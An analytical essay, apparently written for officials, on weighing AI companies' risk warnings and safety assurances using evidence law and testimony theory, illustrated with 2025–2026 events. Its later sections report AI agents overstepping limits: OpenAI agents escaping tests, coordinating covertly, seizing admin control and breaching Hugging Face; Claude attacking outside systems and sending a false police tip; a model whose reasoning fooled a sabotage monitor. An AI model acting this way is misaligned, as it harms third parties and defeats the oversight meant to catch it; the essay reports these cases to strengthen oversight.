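US courts use similar reasoning. They generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception if that person is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The damage can be to their money, property or legal claims, or it can be exposure to a lawsuit or prosecution. In a criminal case, if the statement is offered as one that exposes the speaker to prosecution, other circumstances must also clearly support it.

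The rule only lets the jury hear the statement, and the jury can still disbelieve it. A person who sincerely believes something damaging may also be mistaken. In the worked example, even a company known to be candid gave false warnings about 80 of the 800 safe models, so its warning raised the estimate only to 69%.

Many statements both help and hurt the speaker. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the confession of Reginald Harris, whom police had caught driving with cocaine in his car. Harris admitted knowing about the drugs but said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. The admission hurt Harris, but blaming a more important dealer might have earned him a lighter sentence. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the remarks within a confession that incriminate the speaker.

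Officials can judge each part of a company's statement separately. If a lab admits that its model escaped a test environment and adds that it has fixed the problem, the admission is more credible than the claim about the fix.

A single claim is harder to divide when it could both help and hurt the company. A company that calls its model dangerous may lose customers, but it may also attract investors who want the most powerful technology. If the official cannot tell which motive is stronger, the last row of the table is a better guide than the rows above it. A warning then raises the estimate to 37%, rather than the 69% that would be justified if the warning were plainly against the company's interest.

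### Judging the source and judging the argument

Logic textbooks treat it as a fallacy to reject a claim because of its source. An official who stops listening to scientists after learning that they own shares in their company may miss a good argument.

The objection is correct about arguments and data the official can check. Goldman calls a belief directly justified when the listener has good reason to accept an argument's premises and can see that they support its conclusion. The speaker's motives then no longer matter. For example, anyone with the code could check Anthropic's attack on HAWK.

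When a scientist says "we tested it and it is safe" and the official cannot see the tests, the official has only the scientist's word. The strength of that evidence depends on how knowledgeable and honest the official believes the scientist to be, so a motive to mislead weakens it. Considering that motive is not a fallacy, just as it is not one to ask whether an eyewitness was wearing glasses.

Companies often provide evidence that can be checked but is incomplete. If a lab shares only some of its test results and an outside evaluator can reproduce them, an official can accept those results regardless of the company's motives. The official should still worry about what the company left out, because its interest affects how likely the missing results are to be bad.

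### Why agreement among colleagues adds little

When a second company scientist supports the first, the claim becomes more credible only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman used likelihood ratios to show this.

A candid scientist's warning might raise an official's estimate from 20% to 69%. If a colleague would back that warning 80% of the time whether or not it was correct, the colleague's support has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 69%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the colleague would back 90% of correct warnings but only 45% of mistaken ones, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 82%. If the support came instead from a second scientist who ran a separate test of the same quality, with unrelated errors, the estimate would rise from 69% to 95%.

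In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad way to settle a dispute, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to be cautious about the principle is that followers may choose their leader well. If doctors at many hospitals independently decided to follow one specialist, their choices would suggest that the specialist was good. Colleagues at a lab have less freedom to choose whom they follow, because managers decide who leads a project.

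Scientists at the same lab may have read the same internal report, missed the same flaw in a test and own the same shares. An open letter with 50 signatures from one lab could therefore reflect 50 separate judgements or only one. An official should ask how each signatory reached the conclusion. A colleague who spent a week trying to refute the result and failed adds support, even after starting from the same report, because that colleague might have caught a mistake. Even support from scientists at a rival lab adds little if they used the same flawed test.

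## Judging a company's warning about risk

It is often unclear whether a warning hurts or helps the company that gives it. People argued publicly about this in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then ran its policy work, published an essay based on a speech. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) described signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems as symptoms of something that people could neither fully explain nor predict. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature", in a passage that 404 Media quoted, and wanted companies to be open about what they were building.

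The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

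A company that calls its own product dangerous gives customers a reason to hesitate and governments a reason to intervene. If that was the main effect of Clark's essay, Anthropic was speaking against its own interest, and officials had more reason to believe it. Sacks thought the warnings served Anthropic, because frightened legislators would pass rules that a rich company could afford to follow but its smaller rivals could not. A company with that aim would warn whether or not the danger was real, so officials could not treat its warning as evidence of danger.

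### Bootleggers and Baptists

Both accounts can be true of the same company. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups by voting for the laws on moral grounds, and neither group had to lie or even speak to the other.

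Discovering that bootleggers support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales doesn't tell an official whether Sunday drinking is harmful. But commercial allies can affect what form a law takes. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described an expensive example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). After Congress changed the law in 1977, new coal-fired power stations in effect had to install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to a cleaner fuel. The pollution was real, but the law dealt with it in a way that suited the high-sulphur coal producers.

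At an AI company, the Baptist and the bootlegger may be the same person. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but describes his plan for slowing AI as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Officials therefore have to judge whether a danger is real separately from whether the proposed rule suits it. Five questions help:

1. Who would bear the cost of the rule the company wants?
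2. Did the company back or fight actual bills?
3. Has it already paid a price for its position?
4. Can anyone check what it claims?
5. Do people without a stake say the same?

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's two 2026 essays are the most detailed recent warnings from the head of a frontier lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

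He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators.

On 30 November he followed this with an outline for a US law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block training as well as release. A company could not proceed with a model that reached a set level of capability without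 matching gains in safety.

The newest element was a speed limit, under which a lab would have to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days.

### Who would bear the cost

Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20%.

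Whether the startup has to pay depends on which models the law covers. In October 2026 Sacks objected to a safety bill then circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. It would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he allowed some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

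A legislator could answer much of this objection by raising the threshold or exempting companies with low revenue. Anthropic's response to such an amendment would also be a good test of its motives. Sacks's theory would look weaker if the company accepted the change. If it fought to keep small rivals covered by the law, it would need a convincing safety reason. It might have one, since VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and change.

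Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic more. The speed limit would most restrict whichever lab had the strongest new model, and Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages and strongly agrees with them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted only to keep competitors out would have good reason to ask for the opposite, though such requests carry little risk for a company that expects Congress to ignore them.

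The evaluators are a cheaper request for Anthropic, because it already has them and its rivals would have to catch up.

### Chinese rivals and company finances

Some critics see a different commercial motive. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the big US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports to China. If those controls slowed Chinese developers, every large American lab would benefit.

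But competition from China cannot explain why Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The speed limit would also help Chinese developers unless China adopted one too. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of it. The loss would probably be smaller, because labs could keep using their older models for research during the wait. Officials can treat the request for export controls as more self-interested than the request for a speed limit, which mostly does not serve Anthropic's interest.

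Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the first essay came out, and had just reported two profitable quarters in a row. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". This is a fair point about priorities, but a person can believe that a technology is dangerous and still want to own the company that makes it. A slower race could also save every lab money on computing power, if they all slowed down together.

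That possibility is the basis of a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed on 18 September 2026, six days after the first essay, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Such an agreement could harm customers by making them wait longer for better products.

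US antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak proof of one. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid much of the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves.

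### What support from rivals is worth

Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the September essay within hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported its direction, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Altman had asked Congress for licensing as early as 2023. On the day of the second essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo. They wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and they wanted labs to prove their safeguards worked before each further step. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control.

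Rivals would be unlikely to support a plan that helped Anthropic and hurt them, so their agreement counts against that version of Sacks's charge, but not against the version in which all the large labs gain and small ones lose. Huang's opposition is just as easy to explain by self-interest, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing each other.

### What the companies did about state bills

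A company can praise regulation in general without committing to anything, so it helps to look at what each company did when a legislature was considering a specific bill. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it.

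| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then judged the amended bill probably worth its costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Criticised an early version as too broad; welcomed the final law |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead | Welcomed the final law, but its president helped pay for a campaign against the bill's sponsor |
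| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Did not endorse it |

Musk supported SB 1047 in public, although his own company, xAI, would have had to comply.

Anthropic has the most consistent record of the four, but it has changed its position on an important matter, how early the government should be able to enforce rules. In July 2024 it asked California to limit enforcement actions taken before any harm had occurred. The legislature made several of the changes Anthropic wanted, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he was not certain. In 2026 Amodei asked Congress to let the government block training runs, which is about as early as enforcement can come.

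Amodei's explanation is that the technology has changed. In the September essay he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. Anthropic had also become a market leader in the meantime, which is another possible explanation. If the technology is the reason, rather than the company's market position, Anthropic should keep supporting the power to block training even when one of its own models is at risk of being blocked.

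OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with its statements. Brockman signed the November memo in favour of shared limits, but he had helped finance Leading the Future, the political network that spent heavily against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. He may prefer one federal law to many state ones. OpenAI made that argument against SB 1047 when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Congress has had time since then to consider a bill, so an official can ask OpenAI which federal bill it supports and how much it has spent to help pass it.

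These records are also relevant to Sacks's accusation of October 2025. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before, so he was right that the company was helping to bring about state regulation. His claim about startups was weaker, because the law's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But SB 53 mostly requires things Anthropic was already doing, so endorsing it was not much of a sacrifice.

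### The price Anthropic has paid

In October 2025, the most visible setback to Anthropic from Clark's essay was a quarrel with the White House. By the end of November 2026, the company had accepted larger setbacks. It had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for catching misuse. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, where dozens had already moved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

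Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. This is a good reason to ask for a law, but it also makes the 14 days poor evidence of how worried the company is.

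The size of a company's sacrifice helps to separate candid companies from strategic ones, which would warn whatever the facts. Take the official from the earlier example, who sees a 20% chance of serious risk and thinks the company equally likely to be candid or strategic. The company's warning raised that estimate only to 30%. Now suppose a candid company would accept a costly delay half the time and a strategic one only 10% of the time, whether or not the risk is real. If the company accepts the delay, the official should think it 83% likely to be candid, and the same warning raises the estimate of serious risk to 48%. If a strategic company would make a smaller sacrifice 40% of the time, that sacrifice and the warning raise the estimate only to 32%.

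Officials should check whether a company that delays training gave up as much as it appears to. Companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or an unfinished design. Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused this delay, which leaves open whether the model would otherwise have been ready in November. Project schedules and computing bookings from the summer would help settle that, and the evaluators inside the company may be able to see them.

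Investors did not seem to think the second essay would cost Anthropic much. The company's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but on the morning the essay was published they were up about 8% at $98.85. One morning's trading could have many causes. The investment firm Wedbush also expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes.

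### Whether anyone can check the claims

Clark's claim that models show situational awareness is more useful to an official than his description of AI as a "mysterious creature", because researchers can measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, while nobody can test the description. His fear may be a sign that he is sincere, but an official still needs the measurements.

Amodei's two reasons for slowing down are easier to check. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident on site at OpenAI, so officials do not have to rely on a competitor's account. According to The Straits Times, METR also published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The findings support his claim about acceleration at one company, but they don't show that the process will escape control.

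Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Karpf adds that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid company staff will eventually apply for jobs there. These are good reasons for a government to appoint and pay the evaluators itself, but weaker reasons to doubt METR's November finding. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to support the case for slowing the company down unless it thought Anthropic wanted that case made.

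Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet covers a specific period, March to September 2027, but is hard to score. He wrote only that such agents *could* be capable of it, and if governments or companies act on his warning, a takeover may not happen even if he was right. He could make the forecast more useful by naming results that would count against it, such as models still being unable to carry out a specific network attack by next summer.

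### People without the stake

Several commentators outside the labs take the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waits of 14 days would then add 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

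Mowshowitz also finds Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Critics like him have no obvious reason to want rules that suit Anthropic, so their concern is evidence that companies didn't invent the danger. On the other side, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He doesn't work for a frontier lab, but he is a venture capitalist, and his industry funds startups, so officials should weigh his interests as carefully as Amodei's.

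But none of these commentators had tested an unreleased model, and much of what they know about the newest ones comes from the companies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than results from outsiders who ran their own tests. The UK institute's Zero Energy exercise supports Amodei on how well models can attack a network, but its testers had told the models to attack. The institute's August incident is better evidence on whether models will go after targets that nobody gave them, because the agents involved took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Many of the labs' own staff are alarmed and reportedly think their strongest internal models are unsafe to release. They have used those models, but they also have a stake.

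### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Officials may be able to check a company's warning even when the company has to keep its evidence secret from the public. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the weaknesses they announced on 5 December, but the US government could examine the mathematics without using the models that found it.

Britain confirmed the discovery two days before the companies' announcement. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and when asked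 who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA. To judge how much the British confirmation adds, another government should ask whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves or accepted the American assessment.

The NSA joined two other agencies in reassuring the public, but in a separate notice it called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the danger is serious but not immediate. Burnham's office took that view, calling the risk serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

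That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind the newer encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Outside experts could study the attack, and they pointed out that it needed an impractical amount of computing power. Because the other weaknesses are secret, nobody outside a small group can tell the public whether they are more or less serious than claimed.

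Government confirmation also covers only part of what the companies said. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may be true, but it is an argument for letting the companies continue their work, and valid mathematics does not prove it. An official can accept the warning about encryption and still want someone else's view on whether the research should continue.

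The public can at least watch what the companies do. Both say they will now move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Outsiders can test which encryption a company's public websites use, so by next July they should be able to see whether the visible part of that work is finished.

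## Judging a company's assurance that risk is low

A company that wants to keep using or selling a model has to persuade governments that the model's dangers are acceptable. In the earlier example, a company's assurance lowered an official's estimate of serious risk only from 20% to 13%, because the company might have given the same assurance whatever the facts were. An official can learn much more by seeing how the company reached its conclusion.

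An assurance begins with a claim about risk. The company runs tests, compares the results with a threshold, judges whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim, and decides whether to release the model or keep using it. The company's interests can affect every step, even when everyone involved is honest.

### Where interest can enter

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company published it in mid-August, but the rating covered models as of 15 July. The company chose that date, the list of dangers and the word "low". Its previous rating had been "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By 9 September Anthropic had two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so an official who relied on the report that month was using an assessment of older models.

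For its February report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff to help show that its models could not automate research. The evaluator METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This was probably an honest mistake, but it favoured the company's conclusion, and nobody outside the company could have spotted it without the survey data.

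In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since the February report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, but officials should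 ask what the result would have been under the old one.

Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude attacked outside systems were best explained by a misconfigured test, rather than by misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later withdrew this explanation. In September, after studying the same transcripts more closely, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. Legislators who acted on the letter would have relied on a judgement that the company soon abandoned.

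A company can fail its own test and release the model anyway if nothing obliges it to stop. Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, and dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Even if it did, officials can no longer take a release as a sign that the company could give that assurance.

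### METR's review of the August report

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the argument about misalignment is the most formal part of the 186-page August report. The argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely to be present in all situations. Other claims covered misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the safeguards that might stop a harmful model, and the chance that somebody had corrupted a model on purpose. The report also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed. It included a review by Claude, which an official should not count as an outside opinion.

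On 20 October METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers based it only on the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

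METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on why the risk is low. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model with harmful aims (10% likely), enough ability to act on them (1%) and a failure of safeguards (50%). If these are independent, the risk is one in 2,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to one in 40, even though the other two probabilities haven't changed. An official who accepts an assurance based on a model's limited ability should therefore treat it as valid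 only until the next big jump in test scores. The UK institute's network test showed that such a jump can come within months in hacking.

The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of only the published report would have been too confident in one of the main safeguards. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in September, when it tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed Mythos 5's attack on the PyPI software repository, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

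METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions earlier in the year without being satisfied by the arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. In its review of the February report on automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

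Evidence from public use is good, but it comes only after release. An official deciding on the release would have had to rely on the weaker arguments.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. The models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and copied four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

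Earlier evaluations of the models' alignment seem to have given little warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit, told a US Senate subcommittee that the models had apparently received some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores" on such tests (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Better warnings came from ordinary training runs that nobody had designed as alignment tests.

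According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task without the internet tried to break out and failed. Within a week, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal system meant for something else. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

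On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal system, and the next day OpenAI found that they had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a day later. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. It connected this to the break-in on 20 July, informed Hugging Face and told the public the next day. OpenAI therefore noticed the activity about eight days after the break-in began, and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams had seen agents going where they should not.

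OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and it had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. An assurance that covered only released models could have been correct and still would not have helped Hugging Face.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

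The investigators still learned a great deal. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes their material as more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the sample left out most runs. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, which they did not see beforehand.

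The dates limited the inquiry more than the redactions did. The investigators could explain how the agents organised an attack, but most of the decisions that might have prevented it came earlier, on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those decisions, though that account does include the advice not to stop the run on 27 June, which OpenAI had good reason to leave out.

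Kokotajlo complained about these limits in his testimony on 30 September, and most of what he said agrees with the two reports. As he said, METR had six days on the premises and concentrated on a single incident. He also said that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's dates for May, June and July support him.

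His figure of about a thousand agents in the attack on Hugging Face was rough. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)). The difference hardly affects his argument.

His claim that the agents knew they were going beyond their tasks is harder to check. OpenAI called the hacking an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tests, which could be true whether or not the agents knew. Settling the question would require interpreting their written reasoning, and Anthropic's experience suggests caution in doing that. In July it accepted Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation, but by September it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed from what it had written.

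### A company that reported against itself, but late

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had told each agency and briefed the White House, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

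Officials can believe the admission more readily than the company's claim that the harm was "minimal", which needs a separate check. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so the public can't easily check the claim. The US government could ask its own agencies.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

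Anthropic had also been slow to find a more serious case. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Knowing that METR would read the transcripts apparently led Anthropic to look in a place it had overlooked.

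A government that punished Anthropic for these disclosures would teach other companies to keep quiet. It could instead set a reporting deadline and penalise companies for missing it rather than for having an incident to report.

### A checklist for officials

Before relying on a company's assurance, an official should ask:

- **What result would have changed the conclusion?** The company should be able to name a test and a score, and show that it wrote them down before running the test. Some tests can no longer change anything. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy by August, so a high score on them could not show how much further a model could go.

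- **Who outside the company has seen the full evidence?** It matters whether they read a finished report or could search the records behind it. The official should also ask which dates and models they could not look into, and whether the company chose those limits.

- **Who could have stopped the release, or the test?** Ask for a name, and for the last time that person stopped something. At OpenAI the decision on 27 June fell to the staff on call. The answer should cover internal use as well as public release, since the Hugging Face attack came from a model that customers never had.

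- **What did the company do after its last mistake?** A list of repairs is not enough. OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July, and its agents found another way out two days later. The official needs to see a test of whether the repairs worked.

Anthropic has a partial answer to the last question. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also recreated the kind of test that had gone wrong. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the two newer models. That is a real improvement, but if a model still attacks outsiders in three runs out of ten, the blocking system has to work nearly every time.

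### How independent outside evaluators are

METR worked under different terms each time in 2026, and the company set or agreed to all of them.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Messages, files and transcripts, mostly from one week | Redact non-public information |
| Review of the misalignment rating, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
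| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

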